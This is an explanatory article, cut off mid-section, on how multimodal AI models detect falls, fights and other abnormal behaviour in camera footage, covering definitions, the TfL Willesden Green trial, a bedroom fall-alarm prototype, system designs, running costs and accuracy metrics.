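# Detecting abnormal behaviour in video with multimodal models: accuracy, false alarms and the people being watched

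## What counts as abnormal behaviour on camera, and what is a false alarm?

Video anomaly detection is the automatic search of camera footage for unusual or dangerous events. Software analyses video from a street, station, shop, home or hospital ward and raises an alarm when somebody falls, starts a fight or enters a closed area. For most of the field's history, conventional detectors did this work. Engineers trained or programmed them to recognise a fixed set of events. Multimodal models, also called vision-language models or multimodal LLMs, now do part of it. They are general AI models that take images or video together with text and answer in text.

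When a camera above a station concourse shows a person on the floor, the person may have collapsed, be asleep, or be tying a shoe. These can look much alike in a one-second clip, particularly from high up and through an old lens. The evidence that distinguishes them is mostly outside the clip, such as a stumble ten seconds earlier, the person folding a coat into a pillow, or the person getting up again. Some of the evidence, such as a pulse, is not in the footage at all.

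Transport for London (TfL) ran a conventional detector on the existing cameras at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the "person on floor" alert detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help. It also went off for people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, and for rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. All of them were on the floor, so these alerts were all correct in a narrow sense. But the fallen passengers needed first aid, the people on the platform edge needed a warning, and the rough sleepers may only have wanted to sleep, though TfL counted the chance to monitor them remotely as a benefit.

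### Unusual, dangerous, forbidden

"Abnormal" can mean statistically unusual, dangerous or forbidden. Research papers switch between these meanings, often within a sentence, which causes much of the confusion about accuracy.

Abnormal behaviour has traditionally meant rare behaviour. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) defines an anomaly as unusual appearance or motion, or ordinary appearance or motion in an unusual place or at an unusual time. With this definition, nobody has to list bad events in advance, but some results are odd. In the UCSD recordings of pedestrian walkways, which the survey calls the most widely used test sets in the field, everything that is not a pedestrian counts as an anomaly, and the labels include "biker", "skater", "cart" and "wheelchair". A detector that flags a wheelchair user is therefore scored as correct.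 In an older set from a subway station, a janitor cleaning the walls counts as an anomaly, as do people jumping the turnstiles.

Risky behaviour can also be common. The Willesden Green system produced 2,194 alerts for people who stood beyond the yellow line on the platform for more than 30 seconds. Rule-breaking can be even more common. Fare evasion, which endangered hardly anyone, accounted for over 26,000 of the station's roughly 44,000 alerts (the totals include some rehearsals by staff), with more than 300 on some days. The choice of which behaviour to detect also affected passengers' privacy. TfL blurred every face at first, then stopped blurring fare evaders' faces once it wanted to identify repeat offenders.

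Whichever meaning of "abnormal" is used, the same act can be normal in one place and alarming in another. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a bicycle, which belongs on a cycle path but not on a similar-looking pavement. *A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* (2020) points out that a truck is unremarkable on a street but abnormal in a pedestrian area. Location can also matter within a single image. *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (2025) deals with pedestrians in the roadway and illegally parked cars, which are abnormal only because of their position. The time of day and week also matters. Groups of people entering a campus are routine on a weekday morning, but *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets* (2024) treats them as anomalous in the evening or at a weekend.

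The same scene can be normal or abnormal depending on what the user wants to detect. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, give the example of a hospital that wants alerts for unmasked faces only during a flu outbreak. They conclude that the video and the user's definition together determine whether an event is abnormal. This is a sensible rule for labelling test footage, and it explains why a detector with one fixed definition of abnormality will be wrong somewhere. In a working station, however, the video and the definition are not always enough. If staff ask for an alert when someone has lost consciousness, a person who is asleep may be lying in the same posture as one who is unconscious.

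### Uses and settings

Video detection is mainly used to find falls, violence, intrusion and self-harm. Falls matter most where people are old, ill or alone. Violence covers fights, assaults and weapons, and intrusion covers anyone in a place closed to them, such as a railway tunnel or a back garden. Public authorities also look for hazards from crowds and objects. A French decree of August 2023 permitted a trial of automated detection for eight kinds of event. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, lists them as abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the common direction of traffic, intrusion, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. Being rare was evidently not enough to put an event on the list. The words "after a fall" exclude people sleeping or begging on the ground, at least on paper.

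Self-harm detection is the hardest of the main uses to define in advance because the warning signs are ordinary acts. TfL set alerts for anyone who sat on a platform bench for more than ten minutes or lingered in certain areas, basing some of the time limits on behaviour before past suicide attempts on its network. The bench alert went off 1,953 times, presumably mostly for people waiting for a train. Such an alert detects a proxy for the event, and violence detection often works the same way. TfL wanted to detect aggression but could not obtain a working model, so it detected raised arms instead. This produced 66 alerts at a station that reported no workplace violence during the trial.

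The settings range from open streets, stations, shops and shared hallways to living rooms, care-home rooms, hospital wards, bedrooms and toilets. The range is still widening. In *Sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants*, Midy (2026) reported to the French National Assembly on a bill that would permit such cameras in shops and shopping centres with a high risk of assault and theft.

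A setting is sensitive if people undress there, because bathroom footage is intimate whether or not an alarm goes off, and an alarm brings somebody to look at it. It is also sensitive if people there are ill, because the camera records them when they are vulnerable, and illness can make their ordinary movements resemble an emergency. Confinement makes a setting sensitive too, because a detainee or a patient on a locked ward cannot leave the camera's view. Even where no door is locked, many people have no real choice about the camera. A care-home resident, for example, may have signed a form but have nowhere else to live.

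European privacy regulators consider what the person on camera can reasonably expect, an approach their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, set out in *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). According to a summary by the legal news service Mondaq, people can expect surveillance at a bank or cash machine but not in a sanitary facility. *Video surveillance and GDPR*, a guide by the Polish consultancy ODO 24, reports that the list of places to leave unmonitored also includes treatment rooms, saunas and parks, though the consultancy finds the inclusion of parks puzzling. The rooms where a camera intrudes most are often those where other people are least likely to notice a fall or an attempt at self-harm, so the case for monitoring is also strongest there.

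### From one scene's normality to a question in words

Early detectors learned the normal appearance of a single scene. Ramachandra and colleagues describe how this is usually done. Engineers collect video of normal activity from one camera, compute features of appearance and motion from it, and build a model of what is typical. New video from the same camera is scored by how far it departs from that model, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. Training on normal footage alone made sense because nobody can film every possible emergency beforehand. The score should depend on how unusual something is, so a tall man in a red shirt should score low even if the training video contains nobody quite like him, while a man three metres tall should score high. However, the score does not measure harm. The model also needs fresh normal footage for each new camera, and many of the neural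 networks used for this are poor at learning that location matters, because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

Other researchers trained detectors on labelled events instead. UCF-Crime, a public collection from 2018, holds 1,900 web videos, half of which show abnormal events in 13 categories. A detector trained this way looks for events that resemble its examples, so what it flags is closer to dangerous behaviour than to rare behaviour. *A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* objects that this is hardly anomaly detection, because it covers only events that are abnormal everywhere and amounts to action recognition. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but it probably matters little to a station manager. The Willesden Green detector is of this type. Staff spent many days acting out the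 behaviours they wanted it to learn, including falls on the stairs. Such detectors are limited to a fixed list of events and depend on fine visual distinctions. TfL switched off its alerts for unfolded bicycles and e-scooters because the software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter.

An operator can ask a multimodal model in words whether behaviour is abnormal. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google, clips of one to three seconds and told it to answer 1 for anomalous behaviour and 0 for normal. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training on examples of the task. One prompt defined an anomaly as anything "unusual, unsafe, or unexpected in a typical real-world environment". This definition does not separate rare behaviour from dangerous behaviour,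 and it refers to a typical environment when the difficulty is that each camera watches a particular one. When Yao and colleagues added the names of the events they were looking for, such as fighting and theft, the share of abnormal one-second clips that the model caught with this prompt rose from 4.7 to 39.6 per cent on a standard test set, so the model had missed many events that it could recognise when told what to look for.

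These approaches can also be combined. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a multimodal model writes descriptions of normal activity at a site, and the system flags new activity whose description does not match them. Older methods also learned what was normal in one scene, but they used pixel statistics instead of sentences.

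Letting users describe the event they want detected helps only if the model's scores depend on the description. Song and Lee (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, using only abnormal footage. They supplied the definition of one event, such as a shooting, and checked whether frames of that event scored higher than frames of other abnormal events, such as explosions. They used ROC-AUC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The specialised detector that Liu and colleagues had built to accept written definitions scored between 41 and 49 on three test sets. Four general multimodal models scored between 55 and 71, which is better but still far from reliable. On 43 real videos containing more than one kind of event, giving those four models the right definition instead of a wrong one brought almost no gain, and three of them did slightly worse.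 Song and Lee call this failure "definition blindness". The sample was small, and so were the models (seven or eight billion parameters), so the largest current systems may well do better. Even so, a user who asks for alarms about falls may get one for a fight.

Part of the problem is how people define the events they want detected. *ESOM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first rewrites the user's free text as a table of what counts as the event, what does not, and when the event begins and ends. For a camera watching a station floor, the table might count a person who drops suddenly and stays down, but exclude sitting, kneeling and lying on a blanket.

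### Hits, misses and false alarms

A definition lets us count errors. A hit is a real event that raises an alarm, and a miss is one that does not. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the event it names did not happen.

*Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both misses and false alarms from one multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL. The model missed a fight in a subway, in which one person runs and others help someone who has fallen, and described the scene as typical activity in a public space. It also raised a false alarm over an ordinary car park at night because the picture suddenly became brighter.

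Two ratios summarise the counts. Sensitivity, which papers also call recall, is the share of real events that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten passengers collapse at a station over some months and that the "collapse" alarm goes off twenty times:

| | A passenger collapsed | Nobody collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
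| No alarm | 2 misses | all the remaining footage |

Sensitivity is hits divided by hits plus misses, here 8 ÷ 10, or 80 per cent. Precision is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, here 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often people really collapse in front of the camera, so the same software can have different precision at different stations. Misses are harder to find than false alarms because no alert appears on anyone's screen. Someone has to look for them, as TfL's team did when it watched hours of recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed.

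Both ratios depend on the name of the event. Suppose that nine of the twelve false alarms in the table showed a person asleep or sitting on the floor. If the operator renames the alert "person on floor", those nine become hits and precision rises to 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, with no change to the software. A vendor can truthfully report the higher figure, but only as the precision of alerts for a person on the floor. Sensitivity changes too, since everyone who sat on the floor without setting off an alarm now counts as a miss.

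TfL's staff classified alerts as "Valid (Action Required)", "Valid (No Action Required)" or "Invalid". The second category was for correct alerts that needed no response, such as a member of staff in a restricted area. The litter alert was very accurate, picking out abandoned newspapers and paper cups, but it annoyed staff so much that TfL disabled it. TfL also marked some alerts "Invalid" when the software had read the picture correctly. The fare-evasion detector correctly spotted two people passing through a gate together, but at school travel times many of them were parents with small children. TfL marked those alerts "Invalid" and then changed the detector to ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

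## How does a multimodal model turn footage into an alarm?

TfL's software applied its rule about passengers shorter than the gate only after it had analysed the image. Systems built on multimodal models often end with similar rules. The footage first goes through a series of steps, each of which discards information that later steps cannot recover.

### One clip from camera to alarm

*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) describes how a prototype fall alarm works, from footage to alert. The company Senecta runs it in one occupied bedroom, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial multimodal model from Google. Suppose someone in that room trips and falls beside the bed.

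The camera records heat instead of light, at 160 by 120 pixels and just under nine frames a second, and a microphone records sound. The coarse picture shows a warm body and its posture but no face, which makes the camera more acceptable in a bedroom. It cannot show what happens behind the bed. The camera also closes its shutter for 1.8 seconds about 28 times an hour to recalibrate, so it records nothing for about 50 seconds of every hour. The system is likely to miss a fall during one of these gaps unless it can detect the fall from the sound.

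Every request to the model costs money and takes time, so an event gate, a lightweight filter that runs all the time, decides which moments to send. This one scores sound from 0 (8 decibels above the room's usual noise) to 1 (24 decibels above it). It scores movement in the same way, reaching 1 when a tenth of the picture changes. The gate opens when the two scores multiplied together reach 0.15. It also opens for movement alone if the movement fills more than 15 per cent of the picture and is over three times the room's recent norm. The thud of a heavy fall opens it easily, but footage of somebody sliding quietly to the floor while another person walks about may never reach the model. The log doesn't record such a miss, because the system sends no request. Junca and Junca did not measure how often this happens, although the gate produced a clip for 15 of 17 staged falls that ended out of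 the camera's view.

Other gates use only the picture. Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *MoG-VLM*, compute how fast each pixel is changing (v) and how fast that change is speeding up (a). They combine the two as √(v² + 0.35a²) and take the value that 90 per cent of the pixels stay below. If that value is more than 2.3 standard deviations above the recent average, the model receives three frames a second instead of one. A light switched on or a shaking camera can set this off, which wastes computing time but does not directly raise the abnormality score. If somebody is lying motionless, the model still receives one frame a second. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) is riskier because it gives every frame that its selector skips a score of 0, which treats unexamined frames as normal. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) scores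 familiar-looking frames from similar frames in a memory, so one wrong score could presumably spread to many later frames.

When the bedroom gate opens, the system cuts a clip from three seconds before to fifteen seconds after, or longer if the movement continues. The clip includes the fall but nothing from more than three seconds before the gate opened, and without that context an ordinary act can look like an emergency. A later clip may start with the person already on the floor and so contain no fall to report. The system also holds back ordinary clips beyond 40 an hour, so it covers a smaller share of the activity when the room is busy.

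Gemini accepts video but not temperature readings, so software converts the readings to colours ranging from black through purple and orange to pale yellow. The software fits this scale to each clip's temperature range, so the same warm floor can look different in two clips.

The model then receives eight frames a second, nearly everything the camera recorded. Most systems sample far fewer frames. *VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) takes eight frames from each ten-second segment. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025) takes 32 frames from any video longer than a minute, or one frame every 19 seconds in a ten-minute video. A punch can begin and end between two frames. A system can sometimes still detect an event from its aftermath. In one road-accident video, Dawoud and colleagues' system missed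 the impact but gave high scores while the victim lay on the ground.

Next, the model's vision encoder divides each frame into patches and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers like those the model uses for words. In Junca and Junca's laboratory tests, a silent nine-second clip took 4,394 tokens including the prompt, or about 60 for each of its 72 frames. This compression probably preserves posture but may lose a small object in a hand, so a system that looks for weapons could miss a knife or mistake a phone for one.

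With the tokens goes the prompt. In paraphrase, the prototype's prompt reads:

> Review the pictures and the sound. Answer "fall" only if you are sure that somebody who was standing dropped to the floor. A person who disappears from view has not fallen.

The model has to answer in a fixed form with three fields, here filled in with an invented example:

```
{
  "ends_on": "floor",
  "verdict": "fall",
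  "reason": "A person passing the bed trips and lands on the floor at 4 s."
}
```

The first field can also be "furniture", "out_of_view", "none" or "unknown". Ordinary code can read an answer in this format, but the format turns uncertainty into a yes or a no. When Junca and Junca sent each of 1,001 laboratory requests twice, 41 verdicts changed, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. The prompt can also cause errors. Its last sentence, which the developers wrote for a camera behind a bed, caused many of the prototype's missed falls.

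Code then changes a verdict of "fall" to "no fall" if the person ended up on furniture, because people often drop heavily into a chair. This rule also silences the alarm when somebody faints onto a bed. However, code applies its rules every time, while a model does not always follow the rules in its prompt. In one home clip, the model reported a fall but also listed the person as out of view, a combination the prompt forbids. If the verdict is still "fall" after the code applies its rule, a loudspeaker in the room asks the person whether they are okay.

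### Ways of using the model

The prototype sends the model one question and acts on the answer. Researchers have tried several other designs, which differ mainly in what the model receives and what data someone must collect beforehand.

| Design | Input | Output | Training data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Frames and a question | Yes or no | None | The answer shifts with the wording |
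| Caption, then score | Frames, then only text | Score from 0 to 1 | None | The caption omits the decisive detail |
| Learn the questions | Frames and learned questions | Yes or no per segment, averaged into a score | Videos labelled normal or abnormal | The questions suit only one model or collection |
| Fine-tune | Frames and a question | Yes or no, or a score | Labelled videos or a substitute | Events unlike the training examples |
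| Reason first | Frames and instructions | Written analysis, then type, time and place | Written analyses and labelled videos | Slow answers, and plausible reasons for wrong ones |
| Compare with normal descriptions | Cropped images of people and objects | Distance from the nearest normal description | Hours of normal footage from the same camera | Harmless novelty raises an alarm |
| Check a detector's alarms | Flagged footage and the detector's finding | Alarm confirmed or dropped | None for the model | Events that the detector missed stay missed |

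Asking the model directly is the simplest design, but the wording of the question then sets the operating point, the balance between misses and false alarms. Ye and colleagues tried two questions on InternVL2-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model. "Are there any abnormal events in the video?" gave a ROC-AUC of 65 per cent on UCF-Crime, while "Describe the video and is there any anomaly?" gave 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Longer prompts are not necessarily better. In a test by Borodin and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B caught 75 per cent of the abnormal videos when given a definition of the task, but only 10 per cent when given worked examples.

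A yes-or-no answer also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. *Probe-VAD* (2026) solves this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers before it writes one. It repeats this for increasingly strict definitions of "abnormal" and combines the results into a continuous score.

#### Captions and a second model

Zanella, Menapace and colleagues (2024) present a system called LAVAD in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*. Captioning models describe frames in words, and a language model judges the descriptions without access to the pictures. *MoniTor* (2025), a version for live video, details the caption stage. Five captioning models each write a sentence about the current frame. Software pools these with the 25 sentences from the previous five frames, measures how well each matches the current frame, and keeps the best ten. A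 language model then summarises them. In LAVAD, the language model next rates how abnormal the summary is, in the role of law enforcement, and a last step adjusts the scores by comparing pictures with text. LAVAD needs no training footage, but it is slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that it takes about two seconds per frame, most of it spent on summarising and scoring.

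Errors can enter during captioning or scoring. *HyCoVAD* (2025) includes a caption of somebody "possibly walking or riding a scooter", and on a footpath that difference may determine whether the behaviour is abnormal. Its captioning prompt also tells the model to leave out the background, although location often decides whether an act is abnormal. Dawoud and colleagues, who also caption first and score afterwards, report a failure at each stage. When a person walked in circles, the caption described routine behaviour and the score was 0.1. When a motorcycle drove through a pedestrian plaza, the caption correctly mentioned it, but the language model had not been given the information that the area was for pedestrians only, and the score was 0.2. In the second case, a sentence about the site in the scoring prompt might have helped, but a more accurate caption would not have.

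Dawoud and colleagues add a second stream to catch actions that single frames cannot show. In this stream, a video model describes ten frames at a time. They then take a weighted average of the two streams' scores, giving the single-frame score more weight where the gate or an earlier high score had triggered a closer look.

#### Learning the questions

VERA also asks the model a direct question, but automates the search for a good one. Training begins with a single question about suspicious people or objects. One copy of the model answers it for eight frames from each of two training videos. Another copy receives the frames, the answers and the correct labels, and rewrites the questions. The labels are easy to collect because they record only whether something abnormal happens anywhere in the video. After up to ten passes through the training set, Ye and colleagues keep the questions that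 gave the best accuracy on a validation set.

On UCF-Crime this produced five questions. Three ask about people, vehicles and objects that are out of place or behaving unusually, and one asks about visible damage or unusual movement. The fifth asks about "unusual sounds or noises", although the model receives only still frames. The search keeps whatever wording raises accuracy, whether or not the model could answer the question. The questions also don't transfer well between models. The small model lost six points of ROC-AUC when it used questions that a larger model of the same family had learned.

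After the model answers, VERA averages each segment's result with those of the segments that look most like it, smooths the scores over time and lowers them towards the beginning and end of the video. These steps raise the ROC-AUC on UCF-Crime from 76 to 87. Part of that gain would probably disappear in live use, because a live feed has no fixed end and its later segments have not been recorded yet. *CoReVAD* (2026), which asks for a decision and a description of each segment, also corrects its scores using context from the whole video.

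#### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers this training has to adjust. It leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so that the model calculates with W + BA. Training adjusts only B and A. Borodin and colleagues made these tables eight numbers wide, a width called the "rank". If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, training at that rank adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of four million.

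Borodin and colleagues trained three models of two to four billion parameters on 1,610 UCF-Crime videos, taking about 40 hours per model. Before training, InternVL3-2B caught between 1 and 42 per cent of the abnormal test videos, depending on the prompt. Afterwards it caught between 78 and 91 per cent. Training therefore made the model much less sensitive to the prompt's wording, at least on test videos from the same collection. The method's weak point is its labels, which apply to whole videos rather than individual frames. If a video of a robbery is labelled abnormal but none of the 32 sampled frames shows the robbery, the model learns to call harmless frames abnormal.

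Footage of real emergencies is scarce, so *No Need For Real Anomaly* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, LAVIDA, that trains without it. LAVIDA learns from pictures and videos in which each outlined object has a description. A picture of a dog might count as abnormal when the list of things to find includes "dog" and several items from other pictures, and as normal when "dog" is missing from the list. Once LAVIDA is trained, the user supplies a list of events, and the system scores each frame and marks the relevant pixels. Because it learns to find what is on a list rather than to recognise danger, it may miss an event that nobody thought to list. To save computing, LAVIDA also treats large groups of similar tokens as background and keeps the tokens that differ most from them. This suits a lone intruder in a car park better than a dense crowd, where the people themselves could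 be treated as background.

#### Reasoning before the answer

In *Vad-R1*, Huang, Wang and colleagues train a model to write an analysis before it gives a verdict. The analysis describes the whole scene, then the suspicious event, then why the event is abnormal, and finally its causes and possible consequences. The model first learns to imitate analyses that two commercial models wrote for 1,755 videos. It then practises on 6,448 videos that have only a label for the whole video. For each video it produces a group of answers, and the training strengthens those whose reward r is above the group's mean, in proportion to (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

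Part of the reward comes from a self-check. If the model reports an abnormal event, software cuts out the seconds it named and gives it the remaining footage to judge. The model earns a bonus if it calls that footage "normal". If the model reports nothing, the software removes the beginning or end of the video and has the model judge it again. A change to "abnormal" brings a penalty, because the first verdict was probably based on only a few frames. A model that names far too long a stretch can still earn the bonus, because the footage left over is also normal.

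The written analysis may matter less than the training. Before training, the base model caught 43 per cent of abnormal videos without an analysis, 70 per cent with a structured one and 38 per cent with an unstructured one. After training, the model caught 84 per cent with or without the analysis. An alarm system might therefore do better without the analysis, which takes time to write. Borodin and colleagues found that an untrained model of the same type took 17 seconds per video when it reasoned step by step and four seconds when it answered directly.

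#### A store of normal descriptions

A model's general idea of what is abnormal fails in a boxing gym, where fighting is routine. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* gives this example, and its method learns from the site instead. An object detector finds and tracks people, vehicles and other objects, and pairs those that are close together. For each pair and each single object, the multimodal model receives two cropped images taken about a second apart and describes the activity in a simple sentence. Software turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and stores it unless a close match is already stored.

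New footage goes through the same steps. Its score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the nearest stored one, so a sentence unlike any in the store scores high. One clip scored high because somebody was crouching on the ground, and the nearest stored sentence described a person walking across the grass. An operator can read both sentences to see why the alarm went off, and may also see that the crouching is harmless, as unfamiliar behaviour often is.

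The store has to be built from normal footage from the same camera, about 19 hours of it for the largest test. The short sentences also lose speed and direction, so on two other test sets the researchers combined them with measurements of how each object moved. The object detector recognises only certain classes of object, and the multimodal model is slow for live use.

#### A second look at other software's alarms

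The model can also come last and examine only what other software has flagged. In *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (2026), an earlier stage supplies captions, scores and a phrase naming the suspected activity, and the model goes back to the footage to check for that activity. *PrismVAU*, by Erregue, Nasrollahi and Escalera, compares each frame with one text about normal scenes and one about abnormal scenes, then passes a summary of the scores to the model. The model examines the video and reports the start, the end, a severity score and a description of up to 100 characters. The first stage in both systems already links pictures with text, but a conventional detector could take its place.

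Suppose, as an invented example, that a conventional detector catches 90 per cent of falls and raises 20 false alarms a day. A multimodal model then checks each alarm, confirming 80 per cent of the real falls and 10 per cent of the false alarms. False alarms drop to two a day, but the share of falls caught also drops, to 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). A model that only checks alarms can't recover falls the detector missed, so the share caught can never exceed the detector's 90 per cent.

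The first stage can also bias the second. Erregue and colleagues had a language model refine their two texts using a collection that includes film scenes. The resulting "abnormal" text describes an alley at night, graffiti and people in dark clothing, while the "normal" text describes a suburb in daylight with picnics and dog walkers. Someone walking home through an alley in a dark coat may start with a higher score. The second-stage prompt tells the model to make its own analysis but also includes that score.

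### What 100 cameras would cost

The bedroom prototype's figures allow a rough estimate for 100 cameras. The estimate assumes that every clip lasts 18 seconds, has sound and costs $0.0091, the list price in Junca and Junca's study, and that each review takes the median time of 21.3 seconds. With the gate, each camera sends 9.8 clips an hour, the prototype's rate over 98 hours. Without it, each camera sends all its footage in back-to-back clips, or 3,600 ÷ 18 = 200 an hour.

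| 100 cameras | With event gate | Without event gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clips per hour | 980 | 20,000 |
| Cost per day | $214 | $4,368 |
| Cost per year | $78,000 | $1.6 million |
| Requests in progress at any moment | 6 | 118 |
| Typical delay from event to answer | 36 seconds | 30 seconds |

The gate cuts the cost by a factor of 20 but does not make the alarm faster. A gated clip runs for 15 seconds after the event and then needs 21 seconds of review. Without a gate, clips run back to back and the event happens on average in the middle of one, so the average wait before review is nine seconds. Some falls will be split between two clips. Overlapping the clips by half would solve this but would double the cost.

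The delay figures also understate how long an operator may wait. One home request in ten took more than 74 seconds, and for part of the study the service took 50 to 170 seconds to respond or did not respond. An operator who depends on an outside service needs a plan for such periods, such as passing the gate's own signals to a human.

An operator can also run a model on its own hardware. Dawoud and colleagues' system processes about 44 frames of footage a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, by examining only some of the frames. One card can therefore handle about one and a half cameras recording at 30 frames a second, and 100 cameras would need nearly 70 cards. LAVAD, at nine frames a second, would need about 330. The fine-tuned InternVL3-2B takes 2.8 seconds per clip on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards, or roughly 1,300 clips an hour. One such workstation could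 just keep up with the gated load, while the ungated load would need 16.

How much processing time a gate saves depends on the frame rate it is compared with. Dawoud and colleagues' gate only adds frames to a basic rate of one a second, so it takes 6 to 17 per cent more processing time than that rate alone. It takes over 60 per cent less time than a constant three frames a second.

It also depends on the place. In the bedroom, a warm body appeared in only a tenth of the frames. At a station entrance somebody is nearly always moving, so a gate triggered by movement would open all day. If all 100 cameras reached the prototype's cap of 40 clips an hour, the bill would be about $319,000 a year, and the system would hold back clips at the busiest times.

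## How are accuracy and false alarms measured?

A monitoring system's measured accuracy depends on what the tester counts. Most research papers report how well software ranks single frames. The staff who answer the alarms want to know how many to expect in a night and how many of those will be real, and a ranking score gives neither number.

### Ranking frames

When a detector scores single frames, sensitivity is the share of abnormal frames above the alarm threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal frames above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. The area equals a probability:

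ROC-AUC = P(a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal frame)

Suppose two abnormal frames score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each abnormal frame with each normal frame gives six pairs. The abnormal frame scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half.

Researchers like this measure because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare abnormal frames are, but an operator needs to know about both the threshold and the rarity. A live alarm must have a threshold, and Yao and colleagues call the lack of any principle for choosing one a "decision gap". If a multimodal model answers only yes or no, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it becomes (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) ÷ 2. A model that catches 90 per cent of events and flags 1 per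 cent of harmless clips would get a high score of 0.945, but in a care home it could raise dozens of false alarms a day, as a worked example below shows.

The score also depends on which frames are paired. Researchers usually pool all the test videos, so an abnormal frame from a shop robbery may be compared with a normal frame from a sunny car park. Software that has only learned to associate dim shops with robberies can rank that pair correctly, but once installed it has to distinguish the robbery from other footage of the same shop. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, therefore also computed a ROC-AUC inside each UCF-Crime test video and averaged the results. They examined 16 specialised detectors, none of them a general multimodal model. One called DSANet scored 89.4 per cent on pooled frames but 69.8 within videos.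 A version of another, Pi-VAD, had a lower pooled score (88.0) but a much higher one within videos (77.8). The pooled score is still of some use, since the same detector came first on both measures, but it ranked many of the others wrongly for detecting abnormal events in footage of one place.

Pooled ROC-AUC is also less precise than it looks. The UCF-Crime test set has only 290 videos, and frames from the same video are too alike to count as separate evidence. Abdulaziz and Bondarev drew 1,000 random samples of the videos, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between two detectors each time. If the middle 95 per cent of the gaps included zero, they treated the comparison as undecided. Pooled ROC-AUC showed a clear difference in only 34 of 120 comparisons, mostly between detectors built on different visual features. It showed none where the scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart, although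 recent papers claim progress on margins of that size.

All the detectors also gave systematically different scores to harmless footage depending on its resolution and colour encoding. This has little effect on the pooled ROC-AUC, because it shifts the scores of normal and abnormal frames together. But in a live system with a fixed threshold, one camera could raise false alarms all day because of its picture quality.

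Average precision (AP) takes rarity into account. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and adds up:

AP = Σ (sensitivity now − sensitivity at the previous step) × precision now

For the five frames above, AP is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2/3), which is also 0.83. If the footage contained ten copies of each normal frame, ROC-AUC would still be 0.83, but AP would fall to 0.58, because ten false alarms would come before the second abnormal frame.

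An AP figure therefore means little without the share of abnormal frames in the test set. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, found that random scores get an AP of 0.075 on UCF-Crime and 0.231 on XD-Violence, a collection of web videos and film scenes. Dai and colleagues follow the common practice of reporting ROC-AUC for UCF-Crime and AP for XD-Violence, so their two results cannot be compared. The two measures can also rank systems differently. In Liu and colleagues' tests on UCF-Crime, the multimodal system LAVAD had a lower ROC-AUC than the conventional detector CLIP-TSA (0.856 against 0.900) but a higher AP (0.336 against 0.272).

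Both test sets contain a much higher proportion of abnormal behaviour than real camera footage. *Cerberus* (2025), which describes a multimodal system, corrects for this by duplicating normal frames until only 5 or 1 per cent of the footage is abnormal. This makes the measured precision more realistic, but duplicated frames cannot produce new kinds of false alarm.

### Fixing a threshold

F1 combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold:

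F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

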